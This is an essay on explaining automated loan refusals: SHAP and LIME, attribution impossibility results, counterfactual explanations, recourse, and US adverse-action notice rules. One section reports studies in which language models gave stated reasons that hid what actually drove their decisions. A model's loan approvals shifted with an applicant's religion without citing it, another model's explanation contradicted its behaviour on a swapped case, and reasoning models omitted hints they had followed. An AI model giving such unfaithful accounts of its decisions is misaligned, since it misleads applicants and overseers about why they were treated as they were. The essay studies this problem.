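Wan and colleagues also ran a field experiment at a public employment agency in Europe. Counsellors at six job centres saw a model's risk rating for each new jobseeker, kept or overrode it, and then rated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, they also saw the six facts that contributed most to the model's rating. Seeing these facts raised confidence more when they matched what counsellors already relied on. The effect of having at least four matching facts was 0.28 points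 compared with having none, but only 0.03 points compared with having up to two. This fits the idea that people treat such lists as evidence for what they already believe about the world. The evidence is fairly indirect, though, because the experiment measured confidence and not the quality of the ratings or counsellors' beliefs about causes. With six centres, some of the effect could also come from differences between them, although Wan and colleagues consider this highly unlikely.

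### Dividing a score among the facts

The counsellors' lists came from SHAP, a very popular feature attribution method based on an idea from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Shapley divided a payoff among players who earned it together by imagining them joining one at a time, in every possible order, and giving each player the average amount they add on joining. In SHAP, the players are the facts about a person, and the payoff is the difference between that person's score and the average score.

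The averaging matters when facts interact. Say a model adds 60 points for having both a high income and a low debt ratio, and nothing for either alone. Whichever fact is added last gets all 60 points, so each gets 30 on average. The number of possible orders grows from 6 with three facts to more than two quintillion with 20, so the software has to take shortcuts such as sampling the orders.

When a model simply adds up its facts, as Maya's scorecard does, the order makes no difference and the calculation is short:

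share of a fact = weight × (the person's value − the average value)

If the bank's average applicant earns €40,000, has a debt ratio of 30% and has lived at the same address for five years, the average score is 450, and Maya's 360 divides as follows:

| Fact | Maya | Average | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€1,000s) | 30 | 40 | +4 | −40 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 40 | 30 | −2 | −20 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | +10 | −30 |
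| Total | | | | −90 |

These shares explain why Maya scored 90 points below average, but she wanted to know why she missed the cut-off of 400. The average is also an odd comparison. Wan and colleagues point out that it may not match any real or possible applicant, and that people find it hard to interpret. The choice of comparison group can also change which facts appear to matter. If the average income were €30,000, Maya's income would get a share of zero, although another €1,000 would still add 4 points to her score.

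SHAP in its usual form also ignores how one fact affects another. A raise would increase Maya's score both directly and by lowering her debt ratio, but the table attributes only the direct effect to income. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that includes indirect effects. To use it, the bank would need to know how income actually affects debt, which it can't learn from its model. The result would still explain only Maya's score, not whether she will repay.

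LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, generates many hypothetical applicants similar to Maya and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, giving the most similar applicants the most influence. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and they describe the model only for applicants similar to Maya. If a complex model gives 10 points for each of the first three years at an address and nothing after that, LIME might report about 10 points a year for Maya, who has been at hers for two years, even though she would gain no points after her third year.

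### How attributions can mislead

Rudin cites a real case of an unfaithful explanation, the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a tool for predicting re-arrest. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through them. If so, a model that includes race could reproduce the scores fairly well without describing how COMPAS computes them. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

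Correlated facts also make rankings unreliable. If years at an address and years with an employer carry nearly the same information, one model might rely on the address and an equally accurate one on the employer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated facts can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations with two equally important facts, the ranking reversed about half the time. A bank could still tell Maya faithfully which fact its model relied on, but she should give the order little weight, because refitting the model might reverse it.

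In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what anyone can infer from an attribution. Their theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares always add up to the difference between the person's score and the average, as Maya's add up to −90. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate contributions, each fact gets the share it would get on its own.

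The theorem also assumes that the fact in question can vary continuously around the person's value, and that the comparison group includes people whose values are further away. The model must come from a family flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined at angles, which is true of reasonably large neural networks. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution cannot count on doing better than random guessing about how a change in that fact would affect the score. For example, a test that always has at least an 80% chance of detecting a falling score will, for some models, also have an 80% chance of mistaking a rising score for a falling one.

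A small example shows why. Say the comparison group consists of two people who earn €20,000 and €60,000, and two models give these points for income:

| Income | €20,000 | €25,000 | €30,000 (Maya) | €35,000 | €60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Model B | 60 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 140 |

Both models give Maya 100 points and the comparison group an average of 100, so her income gets a share of zero in each. But a raise of €5,000 would gain her 20 points under model A and lose her 20 under model B. The share depends on how the model scores people whose incomes are far from Maya's, so it can't be used to predict how a small change in her income would affect her score. A model may therefore use a fact that gets a share of zero, and a higher value for a fact with a positive share may not raise the score.

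The theorem covers the worst case, and real models may behave better. It does not apply to scorecards, where anyone who knows the averages can usually work back from the shares to the weights. It also doesn't directly apply to boosted trees, which are common in credit scoring, because their output moves in steps. A similar example looks easy to build out of steps, though. To test how much the problem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all tests. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

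Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct method of changing the fact and running the model again. They calculate that, if the model's output doesn't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs could be enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether it is sensitive to small changes in ten facts. A bank can easily do this with its own model, but Maya can't. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to take advice from a SHAP chart, but a weak argument against explaining scores in general.

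### Readable models and the cost in accuracy

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule that Rudin, who favours readable models over explained ones, proposed for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Under the rule, nobody could use an opaque model for these decisions without proving that no readable model was similarly accurate. The paper predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be available.

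Credit scoring is a good place to examine the loss of accuracy because researchers have compared methods on lending data for decades. They often use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a 2015 comparison of 41 methods found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3–5 points, meaning they ranked 3–5 more of every 100 such pairs correctly. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that lenders are unwilling to give up this kind of advantage.

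The newest opaque models may extend it. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan default datasets. Large models that other researchers had pretrained on a wide range of tables, many of them artificial, performed best on average. Their advantage was largest where data were scarce or defaults were rare.

But a comparison with old-fashioned scorecards can exaggerate how much accuracy lenders lose by using a readable model. Baesens and colleagues note that newer readable models often sacrifice little accuracy. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines, the type of model Amsterdam reportedly used for Smart Check, as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost, a leading boosted-tree method. Rudin seems too optimistic about the simplest models, since a few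 points of AUC can mean many wrong refusals at a large lender. The proposed rule still looks reasonable, because it would make lenders try the better readable models before claiming they need an opaque one.

### When a language model states its own reasons

Language models can now assess an applicant and explain the assessment in ordinary prose. A model generates this explanation the way it generates any other text, so the explanation isn't necessarily an accurate record of how the model decided. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection.

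The easiest task for a language model is to describe a decision that explicit rules have already made. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on this, using seven sets of rules for areas such as food assistance, student aid and computer access. Depending on the model, 74–97% of the explanations gave a true reason. When several reasons applied, it was harder to name enough of them to make a different decision possible. Models did this 23% to 99% of the time, and the most capable ones did it at least 92% of the time.

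A lender with an opaque model might instead have a language model turn its SHAP values into a letter. The letter may misrepresent the values, which may themselves misrepresent the scoring model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that fluent writing can make an unfounded reason more persuasive than the correct one.

Other experiments study language models that make the decision themselves. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four small models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. They asked each model whether a given fact had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answer with the direction SHAP estimated from the model's own predictions. When the models also had to give a rationale, average agreement ranged from 29% to 57%, where guessing would get 33%. These results are poor,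 but the test was rather harsh because the models were weak predictors and had to describe a fact's effect in general, not in a decision they had just made. SHAP is also an imperfect standard, although it is safer to interpret a trend across many cases than a single share.

Larger models did better on a different test, reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The test assumes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. A model might predict that an employee will soon quit, and explain why. An observer, also a language model, then guesses what the model will predict for an employee who differs in one or two facts, both with and without the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations closed 11–37% of the gap between the observers' accuracy and perfect accuracy. If observers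 were right 80% of the time without explanations, closing a quarter of the gap would bring them to 85%.

The models' explanations of their own answers also helped observers more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests the models' own explanations contain some self-knowledge. However, for most of the leading models, about 6–9% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one imaginary traffic accident, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Larger commercial models didn't consistently explain themselves better than smaller ones, so it would be risky to assume such cases will disappear as models improve.

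Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for facts that affect decisions but rarely appear in the stated reasons. Their software changed one feature of an application at a time and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model cited that feature. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. On 2,500 artificial loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the same debt ratio as insurmountable in one and outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

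Someone who read only that refusal would correctly learn that the applicant's debts were high for her income, but not what changed the decision. Some hidden factors were not demographic, and two of the models favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points, mostly without mentioning it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found similarly neutral-sounding reasons in hiring, where interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups.

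These findings are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' more positive ones. A shift of 3.7 points leaves most decisions unchanged, so the stated reasons could be accurate for most applicants and still omit a factor that decides some cases. The automatic edits may also have changed more than intended. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate factors in a quality check, partly for this reason, and acknowledge that some flawed ones may have remained.

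In a related type of experiment, researchers plant a hint about the right answer and check whether models that follow the hint mention it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models mentioned it in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second way of judging the responses put the average at 82.6%, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right when the hint only prompts a model to look for arguments, which it then states in full. The objection is weaker in the loan example, where the model described the same debt ratio in opposite ways.

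Researchers mostly discovered these mismatches by changing a fact and running the model again, and lenders could do the same before they send a refusal. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a lender would have to run Maya's file repeatedly, with and without the fact in question. Comparing the results would give better evidence of what mattered than the reasons the model wrote. But the lender can only test facts that somebody thinks of changing. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest what to test, and they acknowledge that they missed any influence it didn't suggest.

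## Why refused rather than accepted, and how to be accepted next time

Changing a fact and running the model again also helps answer the question Maya is most likely to ask, why the bank refused her rather than accepted her. The alternative in that question, being accepted, is called the foil, and the same refusal can call for a different answer if the foil is different.

### How the foil changes the answer

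In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton illustrates this with a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for storing too little food. Both can be right because they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why India has a famine this year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India has one and other countries don't.

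Lipton's rule for answering such questions is the difference condition. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it didn't happen. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, this explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a paralysis that syphilis can cause. If both men had untreated syphilis, it still caused Smith's paresis but doesn't explain why he developed it and Jones didn't.

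David Lewis had proposed a looser test, in which an explanation must name a cause of what happened that would not have caused the alternative. Suppose Maya and a neighbour both have a debt ratio of 40%, and the bank refuses only Maya. Her debts helped cause her refusal and could not have caused a refusal of the neighbour, so they pass Lewis's test. They fail Lipton's because the neighbour has the same debt ratio. Lipton's test is better here, since citing her debts would not tell Maya why the bank treated them differently.

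*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) formally defines the difference condition using Halpern and Pearl's account of causes. The answer to a contrastive question pairs a value that helped cause what happened with a different value of the same fact that would help cause the foil. It leaves out whatever the two cases share. If a program labels a picture as a bee and someone asks why it didn't choose fly, the answer is that the animal has a stinger and has four wings instead of two. Its six legs also helped cause the label, but they aren't part of the answer because a fly has six too.

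Miller separates "rather than" questions, where the foil is imaginary, from "but" questions, which compare two things that both happened. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on the second type, although some intensive-care clinicians had asked to see past patients with similar symptoms, including those with a different diagnosis. Maya could ask either type. Say the bank accepted her neighbour this year and accepted Maya herself last year:

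| | Maya now | Neighbour | Maya last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €28,000 | €30,000 |
| Debt ratio | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Score | 360 | 402 | 350 |
| Cut-off | 400 | 400 | 350 |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |

A higher income, a lower debt ratio or a longer stay would each have been enough for the bank to accept her, so the question of why it refused her instead has three short answers.

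If Maya asks about the neighbour, her income cannot explain her refusal, because it is higher than the neighbour's. The neighbour scores 10 points more than she does for a lower debt ratio and 40 more for a longer stay at the same address. The longer stay alone would have brought Maya to 400, while the lower debt ratio would have brought her only to 370, so the length of her stay is the better answer. Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when there are several differences, some working against each other, as there usually are between two loan applicants. On a scorecard, the bank can compare the differences by adding up points, but in a model where facts interact, the points for one difference may depend on the others.

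If she asks why the bank refused her this year but accepted her last year, the explanation is that it raised its cut-off by 50 points while her score rose by only 10. Miller's general definition allows this answer because it can cite a change in the system as well as in the facts. If the bank listed her debts instead, it would name a real cause of the refusal but wouldn't answer her question.

Lipton suggests that a question about someone else is often a substitute for one about ourselves. We compare Smith with Jones because we can't observe a Smith who never fell ill. A bank can do something close to that by changing a fact in Maya's file. (Maya may also really want to know about the neighbour, if she suspects that the bank treats them by different standards.)

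### Finding the nearest accepted applicant

Counterfactual explanations are a technical way to tell people what would have changed a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender who tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. The paper proposes explaining decisions this way, without disclosing the model, to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change.

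Their method searches for an imaginary applicant who gets the desired score and is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for Maya's facts and x′ for those of the imaginary applicant. The model f, which stays fixed during the search, turns facts into a score, and y′ is the target score, 400 in Maya's case. The squared term is zero if the imaginary applicant scores exactly 400 and grows quickly the further the score is from 400. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts. In practice, the software keeps raising λ and searching again until the score is close enough to the target. The last term, d, is the distance between the two applicants:

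d(x, x′) = sum over all facts k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference in fact k, whether up or down. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much applicants typically vary on that fact. For income, the bank finds the median, works out how far each applicant is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Dividing by this number puts euros and years on a common scale. It also makes a change count for less if applicants vary a lot on that fact.

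This distance tends to favour solutions that change only a few facts, which are easier to explain. For Maya, with invented figures for the typical variation, the single changes that reach 400 compare as follows:

| Change | Size | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from €30,000 to €40,000 | €10,000 | €8,000 | 1.25 |
| Debt ratio from 40% to 20% | 20 points | 10 points | 2 |
| Years at address from 2 to 6 | 4 years | 4 years | 1 |

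So the nearest accepted applicant is someone who resembles Maya but has lived at the same address for six years. This is a good explanation but poor advice, because she would have to wait four years. The distance measures how much applicants differ from each other, which can be unrelated to how hard it is for one of them to change.

Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice that needs refining for each task, and one of their own tests shows how much the choice of distance can change the result. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a simpler distance, the nearest version of one student who would get an average prediction had an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the distance above, the student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score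 rose from 18.3 to 34.9. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving people several counterfactuals instead of only the nearest, but the bank would then decide which of the true ones to mention.

Counterfactual explanations have an advantage over SHAP shares. The bank finds them by running the model on the changed facts, so they are true of the model however complicated it is. If the bank says a debt ratio of 20% would have been enough, an application with that ratio but otherwise identical to Maya's would have succeeded.

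### Why recourse matters

In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that recourse, the ability to get a better decision next time, matters well beyond any single loan. They also count appeals against errors as recourse. People make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better job, and the job to support a family. If a lender refuses the loan, the whole plan is at risk, and the applicant can only make a new one if she knows what would produce a different decision.

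On this view, recourse is valuable even to people who are never refused, because they can plan with some confidence that a refusal would not be final. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, compare recourse to friendship, which is valuable partly because we can count on friends to keep treating us well if circumstances change. They also offer an alternative argument from dignity, that respecting people means treating them as able to plan their own lives, and people have difficulty planning under rules they cannot understand.

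The argument is strongest for people with little to fall back on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve finding that 46% of US adults could not cover an emergency expense of $400 without borrowing or selling something. But these people are also the least able to act on advice. Researchers have classed debt as something a person can change, but an American with a large student loan at a high interest rate may not be able to change it. Advice can also conflict. Research universities may tell an academic who fails to find a job to publish more, while small teaching colleges tell her to stop publishing and teach. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore don't want software designers to decide alone which changes are realistic.

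I find this a good argument for recourse but a weaker one for counterfactual explanations. These explanations give Maya a target, but they don't ensure that she can reach it or that the bank will still honour it when she does.

### When changing one fact changes another

Suppose the bank tells Maya, truthfully, that it would have accepted her with a debt ratio of 20%. She moves to a cheaper flat and uses what she saves on rent to clear a loan that she had nearly paid off. Her debt ratio falls to 20%, but her years at the address fall to zero:

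300 + (4 × 30) − (2 × 20) + (10 × 0) = 300 + 120 − 40 + 0 = 380

The bank refuses Maya again. Its statement was true of an applicant with a debt ratio of 20% and two years at the same address, but the way she reduced her debts meant that she did not fit that description.

Ignoring such links can also make the advice too demanding. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the savings and requires a total of $225,000, so the applicant is $25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, and together these are enough (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

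The paper proves that advice taken straight from a counterfactual is, in general, only sure to work if the facts a person acts on have no effect on the others. The proposed repair is to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest applicant, using a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact depends on the others. For a raise, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what the equations leave open about Maya. Her debt ratio is her yearly repayments divided by her income, so at 40% of €30,000 she must be repaying €12,000 a year.
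2. Apply the action, for example by setting her income to €36,500.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her debt ratio falls to about 33%, and her score rises to just over 400.

So Maya needs a raise of about €6,500, not the €10,000 given in the counterfactual explanation. Karimi and his co-authors also tried the causal method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older, while the causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 people whom the models had rated as risky, the counterfactual method's recommendations required on average 39% more change than the causal method's with one type of model and 65% more with another. Change is measured by how far each fact has to move relative to its range, and the results depend on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed.

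The main weakness of the repair is that it needs a causal model. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other facts, nobody can in general guarantee that it will work without knowing the true equations, and that no amount of data can make up for this. For example, suppose an experiment assigns people at random to move house or stay, and half of each group ends up with high debts. Moving may affect nobody's debts, or it may reverse everyone's position, so that those who would have had high debts have low ones and vice versa. The results would be the same either way, because nobody can both move and stay. But Maya, who stayed and has high debts, would gain from moving only in the second case.

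The same paper offers two ways to find actions that will probably work. One averages over many plausible sets of equations, and the other estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. Both still require a correct diagram of which facts affect which.

Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly because they thought it extremely challenging to build accurate ones and explain them to the public. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving out the links between, say, age, body mass and number of pregnancies, as in one of their medical examples, but a poor one for a bank ignoring the fact that moving house resets the years at an address. Some links are simple arithmetic, and a bank could account for those without knowing any other causal relationships.

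### Whether the advice lasts

Maya may also do everything the bank suggested and find that the model has changed. Lenders refit their models as new data come in, and the advice itself can contribute to the change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many may use tools that generate activity automatically. The activity then stops indicating skill, so the next version of the model doesn't use it.

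The same could happen with Maya's address. In the earlier example, 84% of people with long stays repaid, compared with 72% of people with short stays, but only because more of the long-stay group had stable jobs. If the bank advises people to stay put, and the long-stay group doubles with people who would otherwise have moved, that group's repayment rate falls to about 78%. The bank then has less reason to reward long stays, and Maya may wait four years only to find that it no longer awards the 40 points.

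König and colleagues simulated this process with several artificial datasets and one based on real college grades. In each, one fact influenced the outcome and another only reflected it. After the simulated applicants followed their advice, the researchers refitted the model, taking a third of its data from these applicants. In the college test, acceptance fell by nearly 80% among those who had followed counterfactual explanations. It fell just as much with causal recourse, which takes account of links between facts but still aims only at changing the decision. When the advice was limited to actions that would improve the outcome itself, acceptance rates didn't fall in any of the tests.

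The 80% figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The researchers deliberately made it easier to change the characteristic that reflected the outcome without affecting it, and every rejected applicant followed the advice. But even sound advice can fail. In one constructed example, a degree really does make people better qualified, but the rejected applicants who get one are still less qualified than most other people with degrees. Once these applicants make up a fifth of the data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

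König and colleagues recommend that decision-makers suggest only changes that improve a person's actual qualification. Maya's bank would then probably advise her to reduce her debts and not mention her address. But her short stay there lowered her score, and a faithful explanation may have to include that. The best explanation of a refusal can therefore differ from the best advice after it, which supports the argument in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that recourse is a problem of recommending actions, with its own ethical standards. To give such advice, the bank also needs to know what makes people repay, which it can't learn from its model.

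### What people learn from counterfactuals

A person who understands a counterfactual explanation should be able to predict what the system will do in other cases. The experimental evidence that counterfactuals help people do this is mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to four groups, which saw no explanation, importance scores for each fact, counterfactuals with a single value, or counterfactuals with a range of values. Participants estimated the true answer and the AI's prediction. Only the group that saw ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations, in understanding the model and in demonstrated trust. Single values, the kind in the bank's statement to Maya, brought no significant improvement.

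For Maya, a range might be "a debt ratio of 20% or less". This may be easier to learn from because it also shows that 20% is not a special number, but that is only a guess about why ranges worked better.

An earlier experiment was more favourable to single values. *Features of Explainability* (2022) had 127 volunteers predict the decisions of SafeLimit, an app that assesses whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They predicted 40 cases with feedback and then 40 without. People who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than people who had seen only descriptions of the decisions, but no more accurately than people who had seen causal explanations. They still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than the causal explanations, so their preference was a poor guide to how much they had learned.

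People can also learn something false from counterfactual explanations. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) reports two experiments with 364 participants in total. After seeing such explanations of an AI system's predictions, people were more likely to believe that the factors they mentioned cause the outcome in the real world. Maya would make this mistake if she concluded that staying at her address makes her a safer borrower. Telling people that AI systems pick up correlations, which need not be causes, reduced the effect.

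These experiments tested what people believed or predicted about a system, not whether anyone who acted on an explanation got a better decision, which matters most for recourse.

### Who has to change

Advice on how to be accepted next time doesn't question the refusal and leaves it to the person refused to change. This is reasonable if she really was unlikely to repay and can do something about it. But suppose again that 85 of every 100 people who score around 360 would repay. If the bank refuses all 100 and advises them to reduce their debts, 85 of them will be making sacrifices because of a wrong prediction about them.

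Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who defend recourse, share part of this worry. They describe a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only way to qualify is risky surgery, and doubt that suggesting the surgery is wise or humane. Such advice implies that people who don't follow it have only themselves to blame. They connect this self-blame with research on deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide among middle-aged white Americans. The burdens suggested in a letter about a loan are much smaller, but the basic point still applies to them.

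They propose that the decision-maker offer two options in the same letter. People who believe the suggested facts already apply to them can appeal, and everyone else has until a stated date to make the changes. The date is a useful addition because it could also commit the bank to keeping its offer open until then. Such a letter would help Maya if the bank had recorded her debt ratio wrongly, but not if her file were accurate and the prediction wrong, or if the bank had no good reason to count her address.

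A defender of recourse can rightly reply that Maya needs a loan whether or not the rule is fair, and that she is better off knowing how to satisfy it. That is a good reason to tell her. But if the rule is unjustified, it harms her further by keeping her for four years at an address she would rather leave, even if she then gets the loan.

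## Which reasons are given, and who chooses them

The bank's letter to Maya could have cited her debts instead of her address and been just as true, because both helped cause the refusal. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what caused a decision, and when a bank refuses a loan, the bank usually chooses what to include.

### How people choose among causes

People who explain everyday events have the same problem, and the experiments Miller surveyed suggest they solve it in similar ways. They mostly look for what makes the case unusual. Like Lipton, Germund Hesslow argued that we name a cause that sets the case apart from others. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. It could not have exploded without oxygen in the air, but oxygen is there at every launch, so people cite the faulty seals.

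In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about a Mr. Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left a little early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They were more likely to wish that Jones had taken his normal route if they had read the first version, and that he had left at his normal time if they had read the second. When participants imagined belonging to the teenager's family instead, they more often wished that the teenager had done something differently.

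The cause people pick depends partly on whose point of view they take. A bank that sees a refusal as a fact about the applicant will probably look for causes in her file and overlook its own cut-off score.

People also prefer causes that somebody could have controlled. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr. Bianchi, who gets home late and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. Three of his delays, such as abnormal traffic, were outside his control, and the fourth was his decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly wished he had not stopped at the bar, wherever the stop came in the story. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne then tested a story in which the main character chose several delays. People were more likely to name an inappropriate delay, such as stopping for a burger, as a cause.

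Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe defended this habit in *Cause and Norm* (2009), arguing that an event that breaks a norm is often worth changing next time. This makes sense for a man who stops at a bar, but less so for Maya, who broke no norm by moving house two years ago. An explanation that focuses on what she could have controlled may make the refusal sound like her fault.

People also prefer simple explanations. Tania Lombrozo described to participants a patient whose symptoms could come from a single disease or from several separate ones. Without information about how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. Figures showing that the combination was more likely weakened this preference, but the combination had to be much more likely before people chose it. If loan applicants think the same way, many will assume that the first reason in a letter is the full explanation.

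Selection does help the listener. Hilton counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in the few paragraphs about Mr. Jones, and no one wants to hear them all. Loan refusals can also have many possible reasons. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) collected 2,432 explanations of loan refusals from online workers and sorted them into 60 reasons. A letter that gives two or three of these at least gives the applicant somewhere to start.

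Selection tends to leave out whatever all the cases have in common, like the oxygen in a fire. In lending, this includes the cut-off and any rule that deducts the same number of points from every applicant. If everyone who applied to Maya's bank had lived at their address for two years, they would all lose the same number of points under the address rule, and the rule would never show up in a comparison between applicants.

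People may also notice when an explanation leaves something out. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. People liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification about them. A refusal letter is usually correct but incomplete at best, though people may be more curious about a loan decision than about a song recommendation.

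### Two true answers for Maya

The choice of comparison can change which reason comes first, even on a scorecard with three facts. Suppose the bank's average applicant now earns €35,000, a little less than in the earlier example, and the bank also works out the averages for people who only just passed:

| Fact | Maya | Average applicant | Points Maya loses | Just passed | Points Maya loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
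| Income | €30,000 | €35,000 | 20 | €32,000 | 8 |
| Debt ratio | 40% | 30% | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Score | 360 | 430 | 70 | 418 | 58 |

Maya loses the most points on her address when the bank compares her with the average applicant, but on her debts when it compares her with people who just passed. Both answers are true, and the bank can get either one by changing the comparison, without changing the scorecard or her file.

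The two comparisons are not equally useful. If Maya had the average applicant's five years at her address, she would score 390 and the bank would still refuse her. If she had the 20% debt ratio of people who just passed, she would score exactly 400 and get the loan. Comparing her with people who passed also fits her question better, because the average applicant's figures include those of people the bank refused. But if she wants to object to the bank's rules, it may be more useful to know that the address rule loses her the most points relative to everyone else.

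### The American refusal notice

US credit law has required lenders to choose which reasons to give since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. A lender that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the legislative history presents these reasons as a way to educate consumers. One example it gives is that the applicant has lived in the area for only a short time, as Maya has.

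Under Regulation B and the CFPB's official comments on it, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must give the actual reasons, and if it uses a scoring system, these must be factors the system scored. No fixed number of reasons is required, but according to the comments, more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender scores applicants first and then has staff review them, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

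The comments offer two methods for finding the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These are the two calculations in Maya's table. On a simple scorecard, a Shapley attribution gives the same result as the comparison with all applicants. A lender may use any other method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. This standard is odd because the two methods can give very different results.

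The lender also doesn't have to tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her. Maya's letter could therefore list just "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", with no indication of how long would be enough. And the lender must name a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

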